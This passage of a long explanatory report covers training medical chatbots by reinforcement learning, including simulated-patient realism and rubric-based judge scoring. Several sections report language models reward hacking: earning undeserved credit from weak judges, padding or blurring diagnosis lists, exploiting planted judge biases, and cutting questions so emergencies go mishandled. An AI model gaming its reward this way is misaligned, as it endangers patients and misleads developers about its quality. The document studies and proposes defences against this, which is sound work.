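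Other work on general chatbots has produced similar findings. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users are easier to deal with and give more positive feedback than real users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated people showed knowledge that the people they were playing would not have. ResidencyRL's simulated patients could have the same problem, because their prompt contains the full medical record, including any fact the patient is supposed to withhold.

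Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations, and their human participants were themselves playing a part. The experiment by Bean and colleagues at Oxford is closer to medicine, although its participants also worked from written scenarios. How well its simulated users did on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did, so developers could not correct the simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

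*The Average Patient* (2026) tested 17 language models by having them play people with depression and fill in the PHQ-9, a standard form that rates nine symptoms from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). It then compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. Real people with the same total may have quite different symptoms. For example, one person with a total of 16 may sleep badly and have no appetite, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate. The simulated patients differed much less. At totals of 15 to 24, more than 99% of them reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with roughly half of the real people. Across eight questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real ones.

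The paper's explanation is that a simulator can vary only as much as its instructions and its own randomness allow. An instruction such as "you are moderately depressed" contains little information, so the model fills in the typical level for every symptom. Longer descriptions did not fully fix this. With 400 different client descriptions, only 43 to 68% of the models' sets of answers were distinct, compared with 97 to 98% of the sets from real people.

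People are better at this kind of acting than language models. In one small study, researchers told healthy students to fake an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 90% as often as students who were really injured. The language models, playing an injured student, gave that answer at most 37% as often as the injured students.

When nearly every simulated patient has nearly every symptom, an interviewer that assumes all the symptoms are present looks as good as one that asks. *The Average Patient* gave the simulators real people's answers as private background. These patients lacked about 19% of the symptoms, so assuming that every symptom was present would have scored 81%. An automated interviewer matched the true answers 96 to 98% of the time. The real answers also restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

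ResidencyRL's patients should do better than patients simulated from a one-line description, because each case file lists specific symptoms the patient has and doesn't have. But a language model wrote those files, and if it tends to write typical patients, the cases will already lack variety before any simulator plays them.

### Looking realistic and behaving like a patient

Liévin and colleagues, however, report that clinicians judged 99 of 100 encounters realistic. They conclude that the simulation is good enough to develop skills that transfer to other settings, but accept that simulated patients still differ from real ones.

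The 100 encounters came from a separate test set, for which clinicians had designed the patients and decided in advance what each would disclose and when. The result is therefore weak evidence about the cases that Gemini wrote for training. The researchers also dropped three of the 100 from their main comparison because of discrepancies in the simulator's behavior. Clinicians called only one encounter unrealistic, so they did not flag at least two of those three.

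Looking realistic is a fairly easy test for a simulated patient to pass. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, showed 50 psychology students short medical dialogues and asked whether a person or a computer had played the patient. The students recognised only 42% of the computer's dialogues. Half of the students had received a hint that computers write more formally and avoid "um" and "ah", but even they recognised only about half of the computer's dialogues. Yet a statistical analysis of the same material found clear differences in vocabulary and emotional range between the computer's dialogues and the human ones. The human "patients" were doctors acting, so the study did not compare the computer with real patients.

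A more basic difficulty is that a reader judges one conversation at a time. Suppose 100 simulated patients with angina all say yes when asked whether exertion brings on the pain. Each conversation is believable, because many real patients say yes. But suppose 30 out of 100 real patients would say no, perhaps because they have stopped climbing stairs. Then the simulation as a whole is wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from any single transcript.

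This matters more in reinforcement learning. The doctor model tries different questions and learns from the answers, so the simulator has to predict correctly what a patient would have said to a question that no doctor asked.

Human actors have limits too. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that no study has shown that assessments with patient-actors can detect or predict harm to people in therapy. Testing whether they can requires studies with real patients.

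But an imperfect simulator can still be useful. Engineers have successfully trained robots in crude simulations, often by varying the simulation so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. ResidencyRL similarly varies its simulated patients' personalities and levels of deception, which should work as long as the variations include what real patients do.

Simulated patients are also more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots by having simulated users message them on WhatsApp. In one exchange, a chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, then withdrew its advice when the user played the symptom down without adding new medical information. The fault is real even though the user was simulated, because an actual patient could easily write the same message. However, developers can't learn from the simulation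 how many patients would write it.

### Checks a builder can run

The easiest check is to compare each conversation with its case file. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark built from real general practice records, two senior physicians read 32 simulated conversations. They found 96.9% of the patient's turns consistent with the record and 93.8% plausible, but the patient did not act out its assigned personality in one out of eight conversations.

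A judge model can do this on a larger scale. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) checked 1,786 medical statements in 100 conversations and rated 96 to 99% of them accurate. Each conversation contained about 18 statements, so at 98% accuracy, about three conversations in ten would contain at least one error if errors are independent. Builders should therefore report errors per conversation as well as per statement, and look separately at errors in the facts that decide the diagnosis.

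Builders should also measure how easily hidden facts come out. They can ask the same simulated patient an open question and a direct question 50 times each. Wendi should never name lisinopril when asked "do you take anything?" and should nearly always name it when asked for the exact drug. If she often names it too early, the doctor model gets no practice in asking. Physicians reviewing the simulator in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) noticed two related faults. Some patients suddenly disclosed an important symptom late in the conversation, and some offered their own list of possible diagnoses.

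Recorded consultations allow a stricter comparison. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the clinicians' questions from 21 recorded interviews with human actors and put them, in order, to ten language models. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply, compared with 13.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 36.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 89.7 for Mixtral-8x7B. All ten models hesitated less than the actors and kept closer to the wording of the question. A builder with real transcripts can do the same with real patients' answers, and should also count how often patients say no, say they don't know, or answer a different question. One limitation is that the questions are fixed, so once an answer differs from the original, the next question may no longer make sense.

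Builders can check for variety by taking simulated patients with the same diagnosis and severity, counting how many lack each typical symptom, and comparing the counts with clinic records. If nearly all the simulated patients have nearly all the symptoms, builders should rewrite the cases using the symptom patterns of real, de-identified patients.

The most informative check is to compare the simulator with real people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For a diagnostic chatbot, that could mean 30 cases, each played by several members of the public who have read a short description of the symptoms in everyday language. The builders would then check whether the cases that are hard with people are also hard with the simulator, and whether the better of two doctor models in simulation is also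 better with people. They should use only some of the human conversations to improve the simulator and keep the rest for this check, since otherwise they could tune the simulator to match the conversations they test it on.

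## Scoring the conversations without rewarding the wrong thing

For each criterion in the rubric, a judge model returns a yes or no, or a rating, usually with a sentence of explanation. Software then uses a formula to combine these results into one score. The judge can misapply a criterion, and the formula can also give a high score to a conversation that should have failed.

### ResidencyRL's reward

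ResidencyRL scores each consultation with eight separate calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each call covers one group of criteria and includes the case file with the correct diagnosis. Liévin and colleagues split the scoring so that one quality would not mask another. A warm tone, for example, should not raise the mark for a wrong drug dose.

The judge rates 26 items, nearly all of them from 1 to 5. The software converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings within six dimensions. It then calculates:

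*Score* = 3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

In an invented conversation with the man who has unstable angina but thinks it is heartburn, the doctor model writes kind replies, clear questions and tidy notes. But it diagnoses acid reflux, ranks angina near the bottom of its list of possible diagnoses, and recommends an antacid and a routine appointment.

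| Dimension | Average rating | On a 0–1 scale | Most it can add | Points (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| History-taking | 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Communication | 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Documentation | 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Style | 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Total | | | 3.00 | 1.67 |

Before penalties, a conversation that could have killed the patient earns more than half the available points. The penalties are meant to correct this. The doctor model loses 3 points for an action that is dangerous for this particular patient, 2 for inventing clinical information and 1 for any other safety violation, with smaller deductions for faulty tool calls and for running past 30 turns. If the judge counts the antacid advice as a 1-point violation, the score falls to 0.67.

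If the man came from the collection of safety cases, the conversation would instead score −1.33, because those cases carry four further penalties. The doctor model loses 3 points for advising less urgency than the case requires, 3 for missing a red flag, 3 for an action that the case's own safety rules forbid, and 2 for leaving out a critical screening question, though total penalties are capped at 3. But safety cases make up only 2% of the training mixture. In an ordinary case, advising too little urgency mainly lowers the management ratings, and urgency is one of six such ratings. If the six count equally, dropping from 5 to 1 on urgency alone lowers the score by 0.17 points, half of what good communication can add.

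This matters less when the attempts at a case differ in their triage. GRPO compares the attempts with one another, so if another attempt sends the man to hospital and scores 2.5, the update still makes the antacid advice less likely. But if every attempt under-triages him, the scores differ only because of things like courtesy and note-taking, and the update reinforces the dangerous conversations that did best on those.

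Developers could extend the under-triage penalty to every case, but they would also need to set a penalty for over-triage. Suppose the doctor model loses 3 points for under-triage and 0.17 for sending a patient to hospital needlessly. It then gets its best expected score by sending the patient whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds about 5%. That may be a reasonable threshold for chest pain, but clinicians should choose it deliberately rather than let it result from penalties that were set without considering it.

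### A judge that gives credit too easily

The most detailed measurements of how a judge's mistakes affect training come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. The model wrote single answers instead of holding consultations, so the experiment can't show how a judge's mistakes affect the questions a doctor model asks.

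They trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. They also ran both versions on science prompts. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers again but had no influence on training.

On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92%. The weak judge gave undeserved credit on about 10% of criteria and the strong one on about 5%. Even modest differences like these matter, because reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that earns undeserved credit more common.

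To measure this, the researchers tested the model on 300 held-out prompts every 25 training steps. They picked out the newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge accepted at this test but had not accepted at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of them that all three panel models reject, with each criterion counted by its weight:

*Exploitation rate* = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

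If the judge newly credits 40 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%. A criterion is left out of the count if even one panel model accepts it, so the rate probably understates the problem.

The medical exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The science rate rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. Models two and four times the size, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, showed almost the same rise, so a more capable doctor model might not solve the problem.

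The share of false credits can also rise because genuine improvements have become rarer, even if the number of false credits stays the same. Either way, more training had stopped helping. The panel's score for the weak-judge medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, whereas the weak judge's own score peaked at or near the end of the run.

HealthBench showed the same reversal with a different grader. The weak-judge model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain, although their published scores imply 19%. The strong-judge model reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. Developers who watched only the weak judge's score would have kept training and released a worse model.

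The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. For example, it might accept a warning about angina pain on exertion when the criterion also required one about pain at rest. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, the answer matched the general topic but not the specific claim, as when a paragraph on heart disease is counted as a diagnosis of unstable angina. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so clearer criteria should help with any judge.

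### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
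|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The share of criteria requiring a safety disclaimer that the model met rose from 26% to 60%, but its safety rating without the rubric fell slightly. Telling every patient to consult a doctor can satisfy such a criterion without making the advice any safer.

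The comparison without the rubric had its own slant toward short answers, because the judges had to rate conciseness and mark a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. No clinicians compared the two models' answers, and the researchers trained only one model in each condition.

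The ResidencyRL results are more encouraging, since clinicians preferred the trained model in blinded comparisons. Its training rewarded concise notes, penalized long conversations, and began with a much stronger model and judge. Any of these could explain the difference. The Scale AI result is still a good reason to compare every trained model with its starting point, using judges who haven't seen the rubric.

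### When easy points hide a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and attributes much of it to scoring answers by adding up points. A model that misses the key decision can make up the lost points with unrequested advice.

The experiment scored answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measured how well an answer met HealthBench's detailed criteria for that prompt. Appropriateness measured how well it met criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training on summed criteria, Qwen3-4B's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required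 that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers exposed the weakness before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A reward that barely falls when an emergency referral is missing is not ready for training, and any developer can run this test in an afternoon.

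The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of care, such as ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains.

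Under the nine-point angina rubric from earlier, a conversation in which the chatbot gets everything right except the urgency, worth three points, scores 6. If urgency is grouped with naming the condition, also worth three points, and the group earns points only when both are right, the same conversation scores 3.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
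| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with a limit that made answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups, with wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole checklist judged at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary training had lost. Shortening the answers recovered almost nothing, so length alone did not cause the loss. But judging the whole checklist at once is simpler than ProRubric and worked just as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence against adding up scores for isolated criteria than for ProRubric's way of grouping them.

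None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset did better, reaching 66.3, but the model lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions. Here too, another model scored single answers. In a consultation, a doctor model can ask a worried parent the baby's age before giving advice, but the experiment did not test whether grouping helps it do so.

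Strict grouping also leaves the model with less to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of attempts received identical scores, which give the model nothing to learn from under GRPO. Large groups also make the judge's most common error more likely, which is to pass a criterion that is only partly met. A sensible compromise is to have the judge check each fact separately and let the software decide whether the group has passed. Developers can reserve grouping for the few decisions, such as urgency, that points earned elsewhere should not offset. ResidencyRL's 3-point penalties already have this effect in its safety cases, because no conversation can earn more than 3 points.

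### Gaming the diagnosis

A model can exploit the way diagnoses are scored, even though every simulated case comes with a correct answer. The judge still has to decide whether the model's diagnosis and the correct answer refer to the same disease.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 cases from pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. The model read the patient's history and a description of the tissue, then gave a ranked list of up to ten possible diagnoses and suggested further tests. A larger model checked whether the correct diagnosis was on the list.

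The researchers describe two ways of gaming this reward. One is to add rare diseases to every list in case one is right, even diseases the patient's sex rules out. The other is to give a diagnosis so vague that the judge accepts it as a match for many diseases. A doctor model could do the same by answering "a heart problem" to every complaint of chest pain. The nine-point rubric would give it three points for naming a heart condition, although unstable angina and a torn aorta need very different treatment.

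Hua and colleagues added two checks to the judge's instructions. In the first, the judge looks for diagnoses that do not exist or clearly contradict the true one, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer. In the second, the judge compares the proposed diagnosis with a reference list of similar diseases that doctors had considered in the original case, and treats it as too vague if it fits most of them. A model that fails either check loses its points for diagnosis and a further 0.3, on a scale where a perfect diagnosis earns 1.

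They also made long lists less profitable. If the correct diagnosis is in position *i* on a list of *n*, the reward is:

*R* = *e*^(−*i*/τ) ÷ (*e*^(−1/τ) + *e*^(−2/τ) + … + *e*^(−*n*/τ))

The setting τ controls how strongly the reward favours short lists. The researchers used τ = 1.5 once test results were available. At that setting, a correct diagnosis scores 1 if it is the only one listed, 0.56 at the top of a list of three, 0.49 at the top of a list of ten, and 0.15 in third place out of three. For cases without test results they used τ = 0.8, which penalises long lists less.

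With a simple right-or-wrong reward, the model's first lists averaged 9.56 diagnoses, close to the limit of ten. With the ranked reward they averaged 7.39, and accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 31.4% to 38.2%. There is less evidence for the two penalties, because the researchers did not report a comparison with and without them. Only 384 of the 959 cases had a reference list, so the check for vagueness could not work fully on the rest.

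One of their published examples shows that the problem persisted after training. The patient was a 96-year-old woman with a growth on her eyelid, which was Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels. The trained model's first list of ten diagnoses did not include Kaposi sarcoma, and eight of the ten began with "metastatic", including just "metastatic tumor".

For a chatbot that advises patients, the check for contradictions needs care because a differential diagnosis is supposed to include diseases the patient turns out not to have, especially the most dangerous ones. If a patient has reflux, the doctor model should still list angina until it has good reason to rule it out. Clinicians can mark such diseases in the case file so that the judge never penalises the model for including them.

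### A scoring procedure for builders

A second score can reveal that training has gone wrong even when the first keeps rising. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by planting known biases in a judge. The biased judge gave a bonus for a feature such as self-praise, and the study also tracked a clean score without the bonus. On HealthBench prompts, the model learned to exploit three of the four biases, starting between steps 68 and 460. The training score then kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training. It rose to 47.4 after training with the clean judge but fell to 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

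Wang and colleagues also found that the model learned a judge's bias sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature the judge favoured. Phrases of sympathy may be such a feature in medical conversations. But real judges have biases that nobody planted, and a second judge may share them, so the procedure needs people as well as models.

Before training, builders should run the editing test on the reward and have clinicians score a sample of conversations with the same rubric the judge uses. If the judge and the clinicians disagree about urgency, builders should fix the rubric or replace the judge before going further. During training, they should test a saved copy of the doctor model perhaps every 25 updates, always on the same few hundred cases kept out of training.

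A judge from another model family should score those test conversations with the training rubric. Builders can then calculate an exploitation rate for each copy. They should report it separately for diagnosis, urgency and red flags, since false credit for tidy notes is much less serious than false credit for recognising a heart attack.

Clinicians should read some conversations from each copy without knowing its score or how long it has trained. A random sample would contain few emergencies, so they should read extra emergency cases. They should also read some of the highest-scoring conversations, where any trick that raises scores a lot should be common. Even if they read 60 emergencies and find no dangerous advice, the true rate in emergencies could still be as high as about 5%.

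The second score should use different criteria from the training reward, since a new judge with the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. It could combine physician-written criteria for the key decision in each case with a rubric-free comparison against the starting model. It must never be part of the reward. Using it to choose between saved copies of the model also makes it somewhat less independent, so the final test needs cases that weren't used in that choice.

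Builders should write down the stopping rule before training starts. A reasonable rule is to stop when the training score has risen at three tests in a row but the second score has not, then go back to the copy with the best second score. They should also stop if under-triage rises by more than they would expect from testing the same copy twice, even if every average is improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had the model write ten answers to each question, and measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, though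 nothing in the training score indicated that training should stop. They tested this only on single answers, so anyone using it for consultations would first have to check that the gap still tracks the outside score when the patient's replies vary too.

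## Making sure the model still asks enough questions

Even a judge that never made a mistake could train a doctor model to stop asking questions too early. If the judge scores only the final advice, a lucky guess gets the same score as a careful interview. Most people with heartburn have nothing worse than acid reflux, so a model that recommends an antacid straight away will usually be right, but it will miss a patient whose symptoms come from angina. If each question also lowers the score, guessing will score higher than asking in nearly every case.

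Murphy and Saenz built an experiment to find out whether training really has this effect and whether a different reward prevents it.

### Training on the final decision alone

They trained MedGemma-4B, a small, openly released medical model from Google, on three artificial tasks. In the diagnostic task, a patient has chest or abdominal pain. The model can ask about 18 findings, one at a time, and a simple program says whether each is present. When the model stops asking, it chooses one of five actions, ranging from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. In the refill task, it decides whether to renew a prescription. In the dosing task, it picks one of three intensities of blood thinner, weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding.

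All three tasks use the same score:

*Score* = value of the chosen action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

The researchers wrote the rules that generate the cases, so they could calculate the best possible strategy exactly. A chatbot following it would ask another question only when the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than 0.03. In the diagnostic task, it would ask 3.9 questions on average.

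The model was trained with GRPO, using eight attempts per case, and tested on 60 new cases. In the diagnostic task, the average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285 while the average number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8. But among high-risk patients, the average score fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The figures after training are averages over three training runs.

Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the last result shows what can go wrong but is too limited to estimate how often. The researchers counted a case as a success if at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best strategy's score. The untrained model succeeded on one of the two high-risk cases, but the model from one of the three training runs failed on it. The evidence for the drop in questions is much stronger, because it covers all 60 cases and the drop happened in every run. Training also raised the success rate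 on the 35 moderate-risk cases from 26% to 38%.

### How the average can rise while emergencies go wrong

In one of the two emergencies, the best strategy is to ask four questions and then choose emergency treatment, which scores 0.83. The trained model's most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which scores 0.17. This mistake lowers the score by 0.66. If the model makes it in both emergencies, the average score over 60 cases falls by 2 × 0.66 ÷ 60 = 0.022.

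Suppose, for illustration, that the model also asks two fewer questions in each of the other 58 cases and still chooses the same actions. Its score in each of those cases rises by 0.06, which raises the average by 58 × 0.06 ÷ 60 = 0.058. Overall, the average score goes up by 0.036 even though the model mishandles every emergency.

With these numbers, the shortcut would lower the average only if emergencies made up more than one case in twelve. The penalty for each question matters as much. If it were 0.01, the same shortcut would lose 0.024 on the emergencies and gain only 0.019 on the rest, so training would no longer favour it.

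In the actual experiment, asking 0.7 fewer questions accounts for about 0.021 of the 0.034 gain. The remainder came from slightly better decisions.

GRPO can push the model towards short interviews more strongly than these averages suggest. Suppose four attempts at a harmless case all end in the right action, after one, two, three and four questions. Each extra question lowers the score by only 0.03, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the four scores, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In the earlier angina example, the difference between calling an ambulance and recommending an antacid produced advantages of about the same size. Harmless cases are also far more common, so most updates push the model to ask fewer questions.

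### Paying for informative questions

Murphy and Saenz tried adding a reward for questions that reduce uncertainty. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible conditions, or in this task the possible levels of severity. The credit for a question is the entropy before the answer minus the entropy after it. The training reward becomes:

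*Reward* = value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total credit

The setting λ controls how much reward the model gets for an informative question. If a heart problem and acid reflux are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If an answer makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy falls to 0.33, a drop of about 0.37. Multiplying that drop by a λ of 0.2 gives a reward of 0.07, more than twice the penalty for asking the question.

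The researchers used this credit only in training and tested every model with the original score. They also tried a version that trains asking and deciding in separate phases, so that the incentive to finish early does not compete with gathering evidence.

| Diagnostic task | Overall score | High-risk score | Success on moderate-risk cases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
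| Final decision only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| With credit for questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, best saved copy | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

The credit helped most with moderate-risk patients, where another finding often changes the right action. But the model still asked fewer questions than before training, averaging only 1.1 to 1.5 in the two high-risk cases. Its final high-risk score was roughly the same as its starting score.

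Separate training phases caused the opposite problem. The best copy kept asking questions when it should have stopped, so its success rate on harmless cases fell from 48% to 4%. The researchers also used the test cases to pick that copy, which makes it look better than it is. Its advantage on the high-risk cases had disappeared by the end of training.

The dosing task shows how sensitive the result is to λ. A useful question there reduces entropy by about 0.33, so λ has to be around 0.1 for the credit to offset the penalty for asking.

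| λ in the dosing task | Credit for a typical useful question | Average questions | Conversations with only one question | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

A model that guesses in some conversations and asks too many questions in others can have the same average number of questions as a model with good judgement. At the 0.1 setting, the average was close to the best strategy's 2.77, but 62% of conversations contained only one question, so the others averaged at least five.

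The better-looking average did not raise the overall score either. There was little to gain from asking questions in this task, because even the best strategy beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075, compared with 0.161 in the diagnostic task.

### When the most informative question is the wrong one

The entropy formula also has a weakness. The credits for successive questions add up to the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end, so the reward favours finishing the interview certain.

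Suppose the doctor model is 90% sure that a man has reflux. It asks whether exertion brings on the pain, and he says that climbing stairs does, which makes a heart problem as likely as reflux. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69. Under the formula as written, the most valuable question in the interview loses credit unless later answers settle the diagnosis. The question still earns credit on average, because most patients say no and reflux becomes more likely, but the formula penalises it when it uncovers an unexpected emergency.

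Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Information Seeking*, valued questions by the harm they could prevent. A wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 1 if the patient has the mildest disease and 3 if the patient has the most severe. Before each question, software calculates how much the question should reduce the expected penalty, averaged over the answers the patient might give. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the best choice of question by this measure, then compared it with a copy trained to ask whatever would reduce entropy most.

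On 1,000 simulated patients, the share of severe diseases missed fell from 6.45% to 4.55%, and overall accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.2%. The model asked only 0.14 more questions per patient. When both versions had to ask exactly 15 questions, their accuracy was almost identical, but the version trained on severity missed 3.9% of severe diseases, compared with 4.5% for the entropy version. With only one question allowed, the entropy version missed slightly fewer severe diseases.

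A third version treated all wrong diagnoses as equally bad. It asked more questions than the severity version but missed severe diseases more often, 6.9% compared with 4.35% in the same training run. This suggests that which questions the model asked mattered more than how many.

The task was easier than a real consultation because there were only nine possible diseases, the model picked from prepared questions, and a separate program decided when to stop and what the diagnosis was. Two thirds of the patients had a severe disease, so the experiment did not test whether the method works when emergencies are rare.

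A model can also diagnose better while asking fewer questions. *PCQC* (2026) uses the hidden patient record to work out what unasked questions would have revealed, and trains the doctor model on those as well. Across four benchmarks, it was more accurate than GRPO and spent 33.1% fewer turns on questions.

### Losing careful habits learned from examples

In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz started reinforcement learning only after the model had learned to imitate 800 example interviews. Seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk.

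| Refill task | Overall score | High-risk score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After imitation | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then reinforcement on the final decision | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then reinforcement with credit for questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Imitation made the model more careful, but it also made it ask too many questions in harmless cases. Reinforcement learning then raised the overall score to its highest level but lowered the high-risk score well below the original model's. Giving the model credit for questions only delayed this drop. At an early checkpoint, the model trained with credit still scored 0.205 on high-risk cases, while the one trained without it had already fallen to −0.007. Stopping the training with credit at that point would have kept the careful behaviour, but a developer would have known to stop only by looking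 at the high-risk score.

One of the paper's own measures did not show the decline. Every version after imitation could still produce at least one near-best attempt out of 12 for each high-risk patient. That test is easy to pass. A model that succeeds only 20% of the time has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, but a patient gets only one conversation.

The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning could make up for missing examples. Returning to the diagnostic task, they removed 70% of the high-risk examples before the imitation stage. The resulting model had a good overall score of 0.337 on 200 test cases, but scored −0.285 on the 14 high-risk ones. It still handled each high-risk case well at least once in 12 attempts, so reinforcement learning had some good behaviour to build on.

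Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for asking questions raised the high-risk score to 0.092. But the share of high-risk cases with at least one near-best attempt fell from 100% to 14%, and the model asked an average of only 1.4 questions in these cases. It had learned to avoid the worst decisions but not to follow the full procedure. Training in separate phases raised the score to 0.040 and made the model ask all other patients too many questions.

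When the researchers removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, and GRPO cannot reinforce an action that no attempt contains. Developers should therefore add examples of the missing emergencies before reinforcement learning starts. They can find such gaps with little compute by running the starting model several times on each kind of emergency and checking whether it ever conducts an adequate interview.

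These experiments used one small model, and the researchers ran each only once, except for the main diagnostic comparison. No clinician validated the values they assigned to the actions. The results show that a plausible reward can reduce careful questioning, but a larger model with a different reward may behave differently.

### Why ResidencyRL's conversations grew longer

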